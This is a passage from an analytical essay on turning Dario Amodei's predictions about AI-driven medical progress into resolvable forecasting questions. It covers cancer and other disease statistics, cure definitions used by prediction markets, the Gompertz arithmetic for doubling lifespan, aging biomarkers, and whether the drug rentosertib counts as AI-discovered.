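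Forecasters could avoid choosing a threshold by predicting the cancer death rate itself, and readers could then compare the result with any threshold they liked. A fall of 78% from the 2024 level would leave about 31 deaths per 100,000 people, and a fall of 87% would leave 18. A fall of 95% would leave 7, slightly more than the current rate for liver cancer alone.

None of these trends reflects medicine alone. Siegel and colleagues attribute the long decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Between 2014 and 2023, the death rate from lung cancer fell by 4.1% a year, while the rate for pancreatic cancer barely changed and the rate for cancer of the body of the uterus rose by 1.6% a year. Smoking fell from 42% of the population in 1964 to 11% in 2023, so it cannot fall by nearly as much again. Extending the trend for a century assumes that something else will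 replace the gains from less smoking. If nothing did, a century of ordinary progress would reduce the death rate by less than 78%, and AI would have to achieve less to exceed it.

Amodei's target also covers new cases. Siegel and colleagues put the rate at 460.6 per 100,000 people for 2018–2022, so a 95% reduction would leave about 23. But the National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer* (2026) found that the rate rose slightly each year over that period, so speeding up this trend tenfold would mean more cancer diagnoses.

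### Screening, aging and late data

The number of recorded new cases depends on how much doctors test for a disease. In the early 1990s, a blood test for prostate cancer spread quickly and the recorded cancer rate in men rose sharply. Prostate cancer diagnoses then fell by almost 40% between 2007 and 2014, as an official panel advised against routine screening, first for older men and then for all men. In 2020, during the pandemic, Siegel and colleagues report that overall cancer diagnoses were 9% to 10% below the expected level, though nobody had prevented the missing cases. An AI system that found tumors earlier could raise the recorded rate for years while saving lives, and a resolver who looked only at new cases would count that as failure.

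Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival even if no one lives longer. Imagine a man who will die of prostate cancer at 70. If doctors find the tumor when he is 67, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If they find it when he is 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. Relative five-year survival for prostate cancer rose from 68% in the mid-1970s to 97% in the mid-1990s, and the spread of the PSA blood test probably explains part of that rise. Five-year survival for all cancers combined has now reached 70%, which is good news, but death rates are a safer measure of progress.

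Age adjustment can change whether a death rate appears to rise or fall. In an invented example, cancer kills 50 in every 100,000 people under 65 and 900 in every 100,000 older people, and 13% of the population is 65 or older. The overall rate per 100,000 is 0.87 × 50 + 0.13 × 900 = 160.5. Better treatment then cuts both groups' rates by 10%, but the older group grows to 20% of the population. The raw rate rises to 0.80 × 45 + 0.20 × 810 = 198, even though the rate fell in both groups. Adjusting for age by using the original 13% gives 144.5, which is 10% lower than the starting rate. The official figures use the same method, with about 20 age groups and the U.S. population of 2000.

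Real figures show the same pattern. Cancer deaths rose from 613,352 in 2023 to 619,876 in 2024, while the age-adjusted rate fell. Deaths rose again to 622,832 in 2025, according to provisional figures in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). A journalist could use these numbers to report that cancer was getting worse, and a question about "cancer deaths" that didn't specify a rate might resolve that way.

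Death rates also depend on population estimates. Siegel and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both count 613,352 cancer deaths in 2023, but they give rates of 141.4 and 141.8, respectively. The overall death rate for multiracial Americans fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025 even though more of them died. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a change in the population estimates may have had a large effect on this group's rate. Whoever writes a milestone should require the same method for the first and last years and name the publication to use if two official rates disagree.

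A resolver must also wait for the data. According to Ahmad and colleagues, final death statistics typically appear 11 months after the year ends, although Xu and colleagues' report on 2024 came out after 13. Data on new cases take longer, and the National Cancer Institute published those for 2023 in April 2026, almost 28 months after that year ended. For a question about 2036, a resolver could expect the death rate around the start of 2038 and the rate of new cases in the spring of 2039. The sample cancer question in the first section becomes void if no final rate has appeared by December 31, 2038. That deadline leaves plenty of time for the death rate to be published, but would probably void the same question about new cases.

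The first published counts of new cases are also too low, because some reports arrive late. Correcting for this raised the 2022 leukemia rate by 13%, from 13.6 to 15.4 per 100,000. Without the correction, the newest year would tend to show a small drop in new cases that disappeared once the late reports arrived. News stories often avoid the delay by quoting projections, such as Siegel and colleagues' 2,114,850 new cancer cases for 2026. These come from a model that extends past trends, so they can't show whether a trend has broken. Keep It Sacred's *2026 Annual USCS Release* (2026) gives the latest actual count, from federal data, as 1,941,540 for 2023.

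### Measures for other diseases

For most of the other targets, death certificates offer an easy statistic that measures the wrong thing.

Infectious disease comes closest to working as a milestone, but deaths vary widely from year to year. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, from 48,139 to 56,511, while COVID-19 deaths had fallen by 37% the year before. Comparing one mild winter with one bad one would mostly measure the weather and the viruses in circulation. Averaging three years at the start and three at the end reduces this problem. A baseline from the worst of the pandemic would make the milestone far too easy to meet.

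For genetic disease, counting effective treatments for a fixed list of single-gene diseases fits Amodei's promise of cures better than tracking infant deaths from congenital malformations, which stood at 111.9 per 100,000 live births in 2024. Many malformations have no known genetic cause, and many people with genetic diseases survive infancy. The count would not measure access, however. The FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, but its list price was $2.2 million, so approval did not mean that most patients got it.

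The Alzheimer's death rate was 27.1 per 100,000 in 2024, 2.2% lower than the year before. Amodei predicted that the disease would be prevented, but the death rate would be slow to reflect this. People often live with Alzheimer's for years, so deaths would continue long after the last new case. Doctors also differ in how often they record it on death certificates. Counting new diagnoses would be quicker, but a cheap blood test could increase diagnoses even as the disease became rarer. The best measure is a survey that repeatedly gives the same memory tests to a sample of older people. The Health and Retirement Study, which follows about 20,000 Americans over 50, does roughly this every two years.

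Progress against heart disease is easier to measure. The death rate was 157.6 per 100,000 in 2024, down 2.8% in a year. At that pace it would take about 24 years to halve, so halving it in ten would be a real acceleration. That is a reasonable test of "improved treatment", but for "relics of the past" a reasonable test would be a fall closer to 90%. But success against one disease can make another look worse. People whom a new heart drug saves at 75 may be frailer than others their age, and some will die of cancer at 77, an effect that age adjustment does not remove.

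The suicide rate (13.7 per 100,000 in 2024) is the only one of these death rates that comes close to measuring mental illness, and it is a poor guide. Most people with depression do not die by suicide, and the rate also depends on factors such as access to guns. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large federal survey, collects data on adults' symptoms of depression each year. It can show whether fewer people are ill, but not whether those who no longer have symptoms were cured or are taking a pill every day.

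The table summarizes these choices. The 95% figures are Amodei's, and the other thresholds are proposals. All of them apply ten years after the start date. The baseline is the latest value before the start date unless the table gives another.

| Target | Outcome measure | Data source | Threshold | Reporting delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | Age-adjusted U.S. death rate | National Center for Health Statistics | 78% lower for a century of progress, 95% for the essay's target | 11–13 months | The cause of the fall, and people living with cancer |
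| New cancer cases | U.S. rate adjusted for age and late reports | National Cancer Institute and CDC registries | 95% lower | About 28 months | Real progress hidden by more screening |
| Infectious disease | Age-adjusted U.S. death rate from all infections, including pneumonia, averaged over three years | National Center for Health Statistics | 90% below the previous three-year average | 11–13 months after the third year | Infections that rarely kill, and poorer countries |
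| Genetic disease | Diseases on a list of 20 with an approved treatment that keeps most patients well for two years after one course | FDA approvals and published trials | 11 of the 20 | Days for approval, two years or more for follow-up | Embryo screening, access, and diseases not on the list |
| Alzheimer's | New dementia cases per 1,000 people aged 75–84 | Health and Retirement Study | 50% lower | 1–2 years | The type of dementia, and benefits to people still too young to fall ill |
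| Heart disease | Age-adjusted U.S. death rate | National Center for Health Statistics | 50% lower for "improved treatment", 90% for "relic" | 11–13 months | Disability, and deaths that shift to other causes |
| Mental illness | Share of adults with major depression in the past year | National Survey on Drug Use and Health | 50% lower | About 7 months | Schizophrenia, people in institutions, and the difference between treatment and cure |

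The Alzheimer's and mental illness rows depend on surveys that a government could cut or redesign before 2036. Their resolution criteria should include either a second source or a rule that voids the question if the survey stops.

### Two existing definitions of a cure

Manifold's *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure*, a prediction market on whether this will happen before 2030, sets criteria for what counts as a cure. The disease must affect at least a million people, have had no previous cure, rarely go into remission, and either shorten life significantly or be extremely debilitating. The treatment must be a "complete cure" with an efficacy above 50%. Patients may repeat it if the illness comes back, but must not need it continuously. The market price in December 2025 implied a 55% chance.

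The website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026) keeps a public count, which was zero on November 25, 2026. A disease is counted only if a treatment has regulatory approval and leaves patients cured, with the disease "eliminated or durably reversed". AI must also have chosen or designed both the drug's target and its molecule. Manifold requires only that the drug company credit AI with key steps.

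Setting aside AI's role, medicine's past successes should meet both definitions. Hepatitis C is the obvious one to try first. It affects tens of millions of people, chronic infection rarely clears without treatment, and treatment with today's pills takes 8 to 12 weeks. The pills easily meet the website's definition. The words "no previous cure" in the Manifold definition are a problem for them, because older drugs had already cured some patients. Interferon injections alone cured fewer than a fifth of patients. Adding ribavirin raised this to about 40% in the late 1990s, and a longer-acting interferon raised it to just over 50% around 2001.

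If the 40% treatment was a previous cure, no later treatment could count. If it was not, the market would have resolved yes in about 2001 because of a grueling course of injections that often lasted 48 weeks, and the pills would have come too late to affect the result. Any disease that medicine learns to cure gradually has this problem, because the early treatments cure too few people to count but may still disqualify the later ones.

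Whether CAR-T therapy meets Manifold's 50% efficacy threshold depends on when efficacy is measured. The FDA first approved it in 2017 for children and young adults whose leukemia had resisted treatment or kept returning. About 80% of patients in the main trial were in remission within three months, but only about 40% were alive and free of relapse after five years. The therapy is therefore above the threshold at three months and below it at five years. It would fail Manifold's criteria anyway, because far fewer than a million people have this form of leukemia. The website sets no minimum number of patients, but it does not say how long "durably" is or what counts as one disease. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, so a cure for one rare leukemia might add one to the count or nothing.

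Vaccines fail both tests because they prevent disease rather than cure it. The smallpox vaccine led to the only eradication of a human disease, but it would have left the website's counter at zero. This is a serious gap for anyone testing Amodei's essay, which predicts that Alzheimer's will be prevented rather than reversed. The counter also excludes AI that reads medical scans, because detecting a disease is not curing it, although earlier detection is one of the main reasons cancer deaths have fallen.

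GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide treat diabetes and obesity. People who stop taking them tend to regain most of the weight they lost, so these drugs also fail both tests. But in a large trial of people with heart disease who were overweight or obese, semaglutide reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%. If enough people took such drugs, they could help to reach the heart disease milestone in the table without curing anyone.

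Hepatitis C is therefore the only clear pass among the four on the website, and there are no clear passes on Manifold. Counting only cures is defensible if the claim being tested is that AI will "cure" diseases, as Altman and Hassabis put it. It is too narrow for the essay, where half of the promise is prevention or better treatment.

The strictness also makes Manifold's 55% hard to believe. At the usual pace of trials, a drug approved by the end of 2029 should already be well into human testing. The website's nearest candidates are rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that entered Phase III in September 2026, and zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug awaiting an FDA decision in early 2027. According to the website, neither is a cure. Traders may have expected much faster trials or a generous resolver, but we can't tell which from the price.

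A few changes would repair most of these faults:

> Before January 1, 2037, will the FDA approve a treatment that cures a disease on the attached list? A treatment counts as a cure if at least 50% of all patients who started it in its main trials are free of the disease five years after their last dose, without further treatment. Earlier treatments count as previous cures only if they met the same standard. The approval must come before the deadline, but the question stays open until the five-year results appear. The question is void if the results have not appeared by December 31, 2043.

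The list defines what counts as one disease, and CAR-T clearly fails the five-year rule. Hepatitis C would pass, though still because of the 2001 injections rather than the pills. Vaccines and GLP-1 drugs would also fail, so the test would need to be used alongside the death rates and new cases in the table.

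## Measuring whether lifespan has doubled

Death is easier to recognize than a cure, and governments already count deaths by age. Checking whether lifespan has doubled, one of Amodei's targets, still requires choosing a statistic, because "lifespan" can refer to three different ones, and a treatment that doubled one of them might barely change another for decades.

### Three meanings of 150

Period life expectancy is the official figure that appears in the news. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) describes it as a snapshot. Statisticians take one year's death rates at every age and work out how long an imaginary group of newborns would live, on average, if those rates applied to them for life. For the United States in 2024, period life expectancy was 79.0 years. A figure of 150 would mean that a single year's death rates were low enough to give that average,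 and a resolver could look it up once the data were out. The full tables for 2024 appeared in August 2026, almost 20 months after the year ended.

Cohort life expectancy is the average age that people born in a given year reach. Any figure calculated before the whole group has died is partly a projection. If babies born in 2036 lived 150 years on average, the records would show it only in the late 22nd century. Official life expectancy, by contrast, assumes that death rates will not fall further during a child's life, which Owen and Vaupel thought improbable. They expected Anna Bodil Vaupel, born in March 1984 with an official life expectancy of a little over 78, to live much longer than that.

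Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that anyone has reached. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (Pearce and Raftery, 2021) gives the record as 122 years and 164 days, set by Jeanne Calment of France. Nobody alive is older than that, so nobody can turn 150 before 2054.

The record for the longest life will probably rise even without better medicine, because many more people will reach 110. Pearce and Raftery estimate an 89% chance that someone will live to 126 this century and a 13% chance that someone will live to 130. Beyond 110, about half of the survivors die each year. At that rate, a 110-year-old has roughly one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. A 150-year-old with sound birth records would therefore be strong evidence that how people age had changed, but we would learn little from it about the average person. Birth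 records matter because very old people tend to exaggerate their age.

Amodei based his target on life expectancy, and at Davos in January 2025 he again spoke of the average length of life, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Period life expectancy is therefore the fairest measure, although the rat experiments he cites in support concern maximum lifespan. Whoever writes the question still has to choose a target, because doubling the 75 years Amodei started from gives 150, while doubling today's 79 gives 158.

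### How far death rates would have to fall

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise by a constant proportion with each year of age. They double about every eight years, as *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* explains. The death rate at age t is roughly αe^(βt), where α sets the overall level and β sets how steeply the rate rises. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fitted this curve to death rates for American men in 2010–2019 and got α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085, which means a doubling every 8.2 years. The curve leaves out the extra deaths among babies and young adults, so its life expectancy of 79 for these men is slightly too high, though it happens to match the 2024 figure for the whole population.

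Halving the death rate at every age gives everyone the risk of a person eight years younger, so it adds about eight years to life expectancy. Going from 79 to 150 adds 71 years, which would take almost nine halvings, or a fall in death rates by a factor of 2^(71/8), about 470 (about 420 using the fitted slope). In 2024, people in their early eighties died at a rate of about 6% a year. A 470-fold cut would bring that to about 13 per 100,000, slightly below the 2025 rate that Ahmad and colleagues report for children aged 5 to 14.

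The same formula gives the fall needed for other targets, if death rates keep doubling every eight years of age:

| Life expectancy | Years gained | Fall in death rates at every age | Why this level matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 25 | 89% (9-fold) | A century of gains at three months a year |
| 114 | 35 | 95% (21-fold) | A repeat of the 20th century's gain in years |
| 150 | 71 | 99.8% (470-fold) | Amodei's target |
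| 160 | 81 | 99.9% (1,100-fold) | The standard in one Manifold market |

Curing individual diseases would fall far short of these targets. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* found that ending heart disease would add almost four years to life expectancy. Ending cancer would add about three, according to UIC Today's *Research to delay aging better investment than cancer, heart disease*. Keyfitz (1977) explained that the gains are so small because people saved from cancer would tend to be at an age when heart trouble is likely. In the extreme case, he wrote, a cure would only let people die of heart disease instead.

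Eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, although each person who dies of it loses far more. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 30.7 million Americans will die of cancer between 2030 and 2064 and lose 380 million years of life, or about 12 years per death. But only about 22% of people died of cancer under the 1999–2001 death rates, and 22% of 12 years is 2.7 years when spread over everyone. The Gompertz curve gives nearly the same answer, because cutting all death rates by 22% adds 2.9 years. Removing heart disease as well, which killed another 31%, would bring the total gain to about nine years, so life expectancy would still be only 88 if Amodei were right about both diseases.

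To get to 150, medicine would have to slow or reverse aging. Amodei concedes that this is a different task from preventing the childhood deaths that used to hold life expectancy down, but he expects human scientists would have found some way to continue the trend. At Davos he said that if doubling the average life would otherwise take 100 years, doing it in 5 to 10 with AI is "not at all crazy".

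The trend doesn't support that premise. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that women's life expectancy in the record-holding country rose by three months a year for 160 years. Another century at that pace would add 25 years. In the Western European regions with the longest lives, the recent pace was about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women, or 21 and 12.5 years per century. Even at the historical pace, adding 71 years would take 284 years. So AI could deliver a full century of progress and still leave life expectancy at 104 or less. As with cancer, the prediction of a century's progress and the target of doubled lifespan need separate thresholds.

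Reaching 150 may take a smaller fall in death rates than the 470-fold figure, which assumes that death rates keep doubling after 110, an age few people have reached. If the rate instead stays flat from 110, as Pearce and Raftery found, and every death rate including that one falls by the same proportion, a fall of about 40-fold would be enough. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes at least part of the apparent flattening to bad records. No one knows whether a treatment that kept people healthy for longer would leave the flat stretch starting at 110 or push it to a later age.

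### Why a doubling could go unnoticed

Amodei's footnote leaves in doubt whether the official figure would show a doubling within 5 to 10 years. That depends on how the treatment worked.

A treatment that made old bodies young would lower death rates at once, and period life expectancy would jump within a year or two. If a treatment only slowed aging, the benefit would build up gradually, because it wouldn't undo the aging that had already happened. Suppose it slowed aging enough that death rates doubled every 17.5 years of age instead of every eight. People who took it from birth would live to 150 on average. Yet if every American started it on the same day, death rates ten years later would be only about 36% lower than without it, and period life expectancy would be about 84. A person who started at 60 would gain about 12 years of life.

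A resolver who looked only for 150 would therefore mark this treatment as a failure, even though it had done what Amodei predicted for the newest generation. A question designed to catch it might look like this:

> Ten years after the start date, will the age-adjusted U.S. death rate at ages 65–84 be at least 36% lower than at the start, and will the death rates from heart disease, from cancer and from all other diseases combined each have fallen by at least 25%?

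The second condition is there because curing heart disease and cancer alone could meet the first. Together they caused about 43% of U.S. deaths in 2025, by Ahmad and colleagues' counts. Slower aging should reduce most causes of death together, though separate advances against many diseases could also produce a yes. A no would prove little, because the 36% assumes that everyone has the drug on the first day. If inventing and testing it took seven years, only three would remain, and the death rate would be about 13% lower, which ordinary progress could match.

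### The markets on curing aging

Manifold's *Will All Diseases and Aging be Effectively Cured by 2050?* resolves yes if federal data show a U.S. death rate of 0.05% a year or less for 12 consecutive months before 2050, both overall and in every five-year age group from 30–34 to 80–84. According to the market, about 0.9% of Americans die each year and accidents kill 0.04%, so a cure for everything else would cut deaths by more than 95%. Manifold's *Before What Year Will All Diseases and Aging be Effectively Cured?* applies the same rules to several possible dates.

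A 95% fall in the death rate could mean very different lifespans. If every age group's death rate fell by 95% and the rates still doubled every eight years of age, people would live about 35 years longer and die of old age at around 114. If the annual death rate were instead 0.05% at every age, the average person would live 1/0.0005 = 2,000 years.

The criteria fall in between, because they require a different reduction in each age group. The death rate has to fall to about a third of its 2024 level at ages 30–34 and to about 1/120 of it at ages 80–84. The rules don't cover people over 84. If death rates kept doubling with every eight years of age and the oldest group only just met the limit, life expectancy would be about 134. Aging would then count as cured under the market's rules, even though people would still be aging as fast as they do today.

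It could also resolve "no" in a world without disease. Ahmad and colleagues count 184,265 accidental deaths in 2025, or about 54 per 100,000 people, already above the limit of 50. Eliminating disease would prevent some of these deaths, since accidents include falls by frail people and most drug overdoses, but the limit leaves almost no room for deaths from other causes.

One trader on the 2050 market raised several objections of this kind. People who no longer feared illness might take up dangerous sports, a war could break out, or murders or suicides could increase. Some people would also refuse the treatment. The author answered the first objections by pointing to the criteria, which doesn't solve the problem. The author later clarified that only biological humans count.

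Refusal of treatment is a bigger threat to the market than the discussion suggests. If 1% of people in their early eighties declined treatment and kept dying at today's rate of 6% a year, their deaths alone would put the whole age group's annual death rate at 0.06%, and the market would resolve no. Counting only deaths from disease would exclude deaths from sports, wars and murders. But death certificates do not record who refused a treatment, so the best remedy is a looser limit for the oldest groups. A limit of 0.5% for ages 80–84 would allow about 8% of them to refuse.

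The market prices are not much help. In April 2025 the market with a choice of dates implied a 61% chance of success by 2050, but traders had staked only 34 units of play money on it. Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?* had more trading. Its standard is a life expectancy at birth of at least 160, reached after the development of artificial general intelligence, and the price in May 2026 implied an 18% chance. The standard could refer to either period or cohort life expectancy. Period life expectancy would reach 160 by 2040 only if death rates fell about 1,100-fold, while using cohort life expectancy would require accepting a projection. Traders also gave a 24% chance that no such AI would be developed and an 82% chance that it would be used in longevity research without significant advances. On a plain reading, these three outcomes are mutually exclusive, yet their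 probabilities add up to 124%.

### Clocks, trials and animals

Amodei guesses that the most important thing the field lacks is a reliable biomarker of aging that is "non-Goodhart-able". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. For example, gray hair is a fair guide to a person's age, but dyeing it doesn't extend their life.

The leading candidates are biological-age clocks, which are formulas that estimate how old a body seems from measurements such as chemical marks on its DNA. A clock can give a result in months, so a trial would not have to wait for people to die. But *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* points out that biological age has no precise and generally accepted definition. Researchers built the early clocks to estimate people's calendar age, and a clock that did this perfectly would add no information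 beyond a person's date of birth. They built later ones, such as GrimAge, to predict how soon people would die. Among people of the same calendar age, those whom GrimAge rates as older do tend to die sooner.

That still doesn't show that lowering someone's score lengthens their life. The CALERIE trial assigned about 220 healthy adults either to cut their calories for two years or to eat as usual. One clock, which estimates the speed of aging, showed a slowdown of 2% to 3% in the dieters. GrimAge and another clock showed no significant change. Whether the diet counted as a treatment for aging would therefore have depended on the choice of clock, and the trial was far too short and small to show which clock was right. Settling that would take a large trial in which a treatment lowers the score and the same people then live longer.

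Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, use biological age in a forecasting question. They give a 75% chance, provided humanity still exists, that before 2040 someone will develop a therapy that substantially slows or reverses human aging. The therapy must meet three criteria:

- It lowers average biological age by at least 10 years in a group of at least 100 people, using a composite of validated biomarkers.
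- It improves at least two age-related functions or clinical endpoints, such as cognition or immune function, by at least 25% from where they started.
- It causes no unacceptable toxicity, and no severe adverse events occur during the study.

The second criterion is a sensible safeguard against a drug that only changes the clock reading. But it compares people with their own earlier results and doesn't require a control group, so a new exercise habit or practice on a memory test could account for part of the improvement. "Validated" also doesn't identify a particular clock, so the resolver would have to choose among clocks that may give different results.

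The safety rule has the opposite fault. Read literally, it would disqualify almost any trial in the people who most need the drug, because at 2024 death rates about three in 100 Americans in their late sixties would die during a two-year study whatever they were taking. The rule should apply only to harm that the therapy caused.

Even a clear yes to the question would fall far short of a doubling. A 10-year reduction in biological age, if real and lasting, would cut death rates by a bit more than half and add about 10 years to life. Ren and Khoja's 75% is therefore a forecast about an early indicator, not the chance of living to 150.

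Trials that count deaths would be more convincing, but they need to be very large. About 10% of Americans who reach 70 die before 75. The imaginary drug that slows aging enough to double lifespan would reduce this to about 9% in its first five years. A trial would need more than 20,000 people to detect that difference reliably. So even a drug this effective would need a large trial, although Amodei argues that drugs that work very well can have small, quick ones. Counting the first heart attack, stroke, cancer or dementia diagnosis along with deaths would give researchers more events to compare, so the trial could be smaller. This combined measure is probably the best compromise for a milestone due within ten years.

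Lifespan experiments are faster in animals than in people. Amodei writes that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and Fox News reports drug trials in which mice lived 20% to 25% longer. A gain of 25% to 50% in people would raise average life expectancy to about 99 to 118, which is still short of doubling. Mice usually live two to three years, so researchers could run several rounds of lifelong experiments within Amodei's window. A drug that doubled their lifespan would be a useful early indicator, especially if it worked when started in middle age and several laboratories repeated the result. But many laboratory mice die of tumors, so a good cancer drug for mice could look like a treatment for aging.

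### The bet on a 150-year-old

The best-known wager on lifespan will run until 2150. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad told *Scientific American* that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies aging and public health, called him to check the quote. Austad stood by it, and they decided to bet. On September 15 of that year, each put $150 into an investment fund and signed a contract that pays the winner or, more likely, his descendants, according to *The Herald*.

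Austad wins his bet with Olshansky if anyone born before 2001 reaches 150. McCann's early account, *Wanna Bet?*, adds that the person's mind must be intact and gives Olshansky's own upper limit as 130. The latest known terms date from 2016, when the two men doubled the total stake to $600 (Fight Aging!, *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*). Crow reported in *Nature* that both were still confident of winning. Fox News put the eventual prize at up to $500 million, but the original $300 would have to grow by about 10% a year for 150 years to reach that amount.

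The bet is better specified than most statements about AI and lifespan. It sets an age, a birth date and a deadline, and the money is already in the fund. Its weak point is the condition about the person's mind, which needs a named test. The two forecasts are also far apart, so if the longest anyone lives is 145 years, Olshansky's heirs collect the money even though his limit of 130 was wrong by 15 years.

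The bet is also much easier for Austad to win than Amodei's prediction is to fulfill. If the drug that slows aging arrived in 2036 and everyone took it, about 6% of the people who were then 36 would live to 150. That would be millions of people, and Austad needs only one. But their 150th birthdays would come in 2150 and would not show whether the drug had arrived in 2036 or decades later.

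## Deciding whether a drug counts as AI-discovered

Death rates and life expectancy can show that medicine has improved, but not whether AI contributed. A milestone about AI therefore needs an attribution clause, and for drugs that clause has to define "AI-discovered". Depending on the definition, the FDA first approved an AI-discovered drug in May 2022, may first approve one in March 2027, or is still years away from approving one.

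IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, points out that FDA approval records don't show whether AI helped to discover a drug. The U.S. registry of clinical trials doesn't either. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI doesn't cover drug discovery, according to the firm's *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). With no official record to consult, a resolver has to rely on what companies and scientists publish, and companies can profit from calling a drug AI-discovered.

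### Where AI can enter

A company can use AI to choose a drug's target. Software ranks thousands of proteins by how likely they are to drive a disease, and people pick one from the top of the list. This deserves credit because a drug with a bad target will fail however good the molecule is. IntuitionLabs cites Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, as arguing that AI is still poor at choosing targets, so an AI-chosen target that worked would be impressive. But someone has usually already published a link between the protein and the disease, which makes it hard to say who chose the target.

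AI can also design the molecule, using a generative model to propose chemical structures that nobody has made before. This contribution is the easiest to verify, because a molecule has one exact structure and its developers can show which program proposed it. But if a rival already sells a drug against the same target, good chemists might have found an equally good molecule without AI.

In screening, a model scores a large library of existing molecules, and a laboratory tests the best-scoring ones. In 2020, researchers at MIT used a neural network this way to find that halicin, a compound once studied for diabetes, kills many drug-resistant bacteria. AI deserves some credit for that finding, but it did not create the molecule, and chemists have screened molecules by computer since the 1980s.

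Optimizing a known compound means changing it so that it dissolves better, lasts longer in the body or causes fewer side effects. Many promising compounds never become drugs because nobody manages this. But a rule that counted any use of AI at this stage would soon cover almost every new drug. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* cites a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders, which found that AI was cutting the cost and time of preclinical work by as much as 70%.

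When AI finds a new use for an old drug, "AI-discovered treatment" would be a fairer description than "AI-discovered drug", because somebody else discovered the drug. Patients can benefit from such treatments unusually soon, because earlier trials have already shown which doses are safe.

Finally, AI can help run a trial, for example by finding suitable patients. Shorter trials may matter more to Amodei's deadline than anything in the laboratory, so this use deserves its own milestone. But using AI this way isn't discovery, because the drug would be the same without it. The FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, and a definition that included every use of AI would count many ordinary drugs as AI-discovered.

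### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has the best claim to being called AI-discovered, because AI helped identify its target and design its molecule. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The fullest account of the drug's origin is *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), by the company's own scientists, Ren, Aliper and colleagues.

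Insilico gave its target-finding software, PandaOmics, data from IPF patients' tissue, along with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. The software scored proteins by several methods and combined the scores into a ranking. People had narrowed the search in advance to kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and to fairly new targets that a small molecule could act on. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

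Biologists had already linked TNIK to several of the signaling pathways that drive fibrosis, and chemists had made at least two molecules that block it. But Ren and colleagues write that nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. AI had matched a known protein to a new disease, and most "AI-discovered targets" will probably be of this kind.

A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket on TNIK. Insilico's chemists chose the pocket, specified a bond that each molecule should form there and asked for a water-repelling part to fill the space behind it. They made the candidates that looked new and practical, and several bound TNIK tightly. But the early leads dissolved poorly, interfered with liver enzymes and broke down too quickly in tests with liver material. Another round of optimization produced rentosertib.

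AI could still get credit for the discovery here, even though people set the problem and chose among the answers. A human chemist gets credit for a molecule even when a manager set the problem.

Ren and colleagues report that it took about 18 months to go from target discovery to choosing a preclinical candidate, and Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports 30 months from the project's start to human testing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* adds a cost of about $150,000 for the first 18 months, but warns that the time and cost figures come from industry. A milestone about speed would need dated records from the start of the project.

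The Phase IIa trial (an early Phase II study) enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal-sized groups, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhea and low potassium.

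The trial drew attention for its result on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that capacity rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 mL. This estimate is rough because each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60 mg group's gain runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* adds that the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive and that the investigators wanted longer or larger trials.

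The Phase III trial should give a much better answer, with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Insilico announced it on July 7, 2026, and dosed the first patient on September 9. Some reports date the trial's start to July, so a question about when a drug enters Phase III should specify whether the announcement or the first dose counts.

Even a clear success in Phase III would not prove that AI picked the right target. In laboratory tests, rentosertib blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase, but it also blocked several others that help drive fibrosis, so some of the benefit could come from those. Ren and colleagues found that reducing TNIK genetically changed lung-derived cells in similar ways, which supports the target, though only in cells. The evidence that AI designed the molecule is stronger than the evidence that it chose the right target, so a resolver should judge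 the two claims separately.

### Zasocitinib and the boundary of AI

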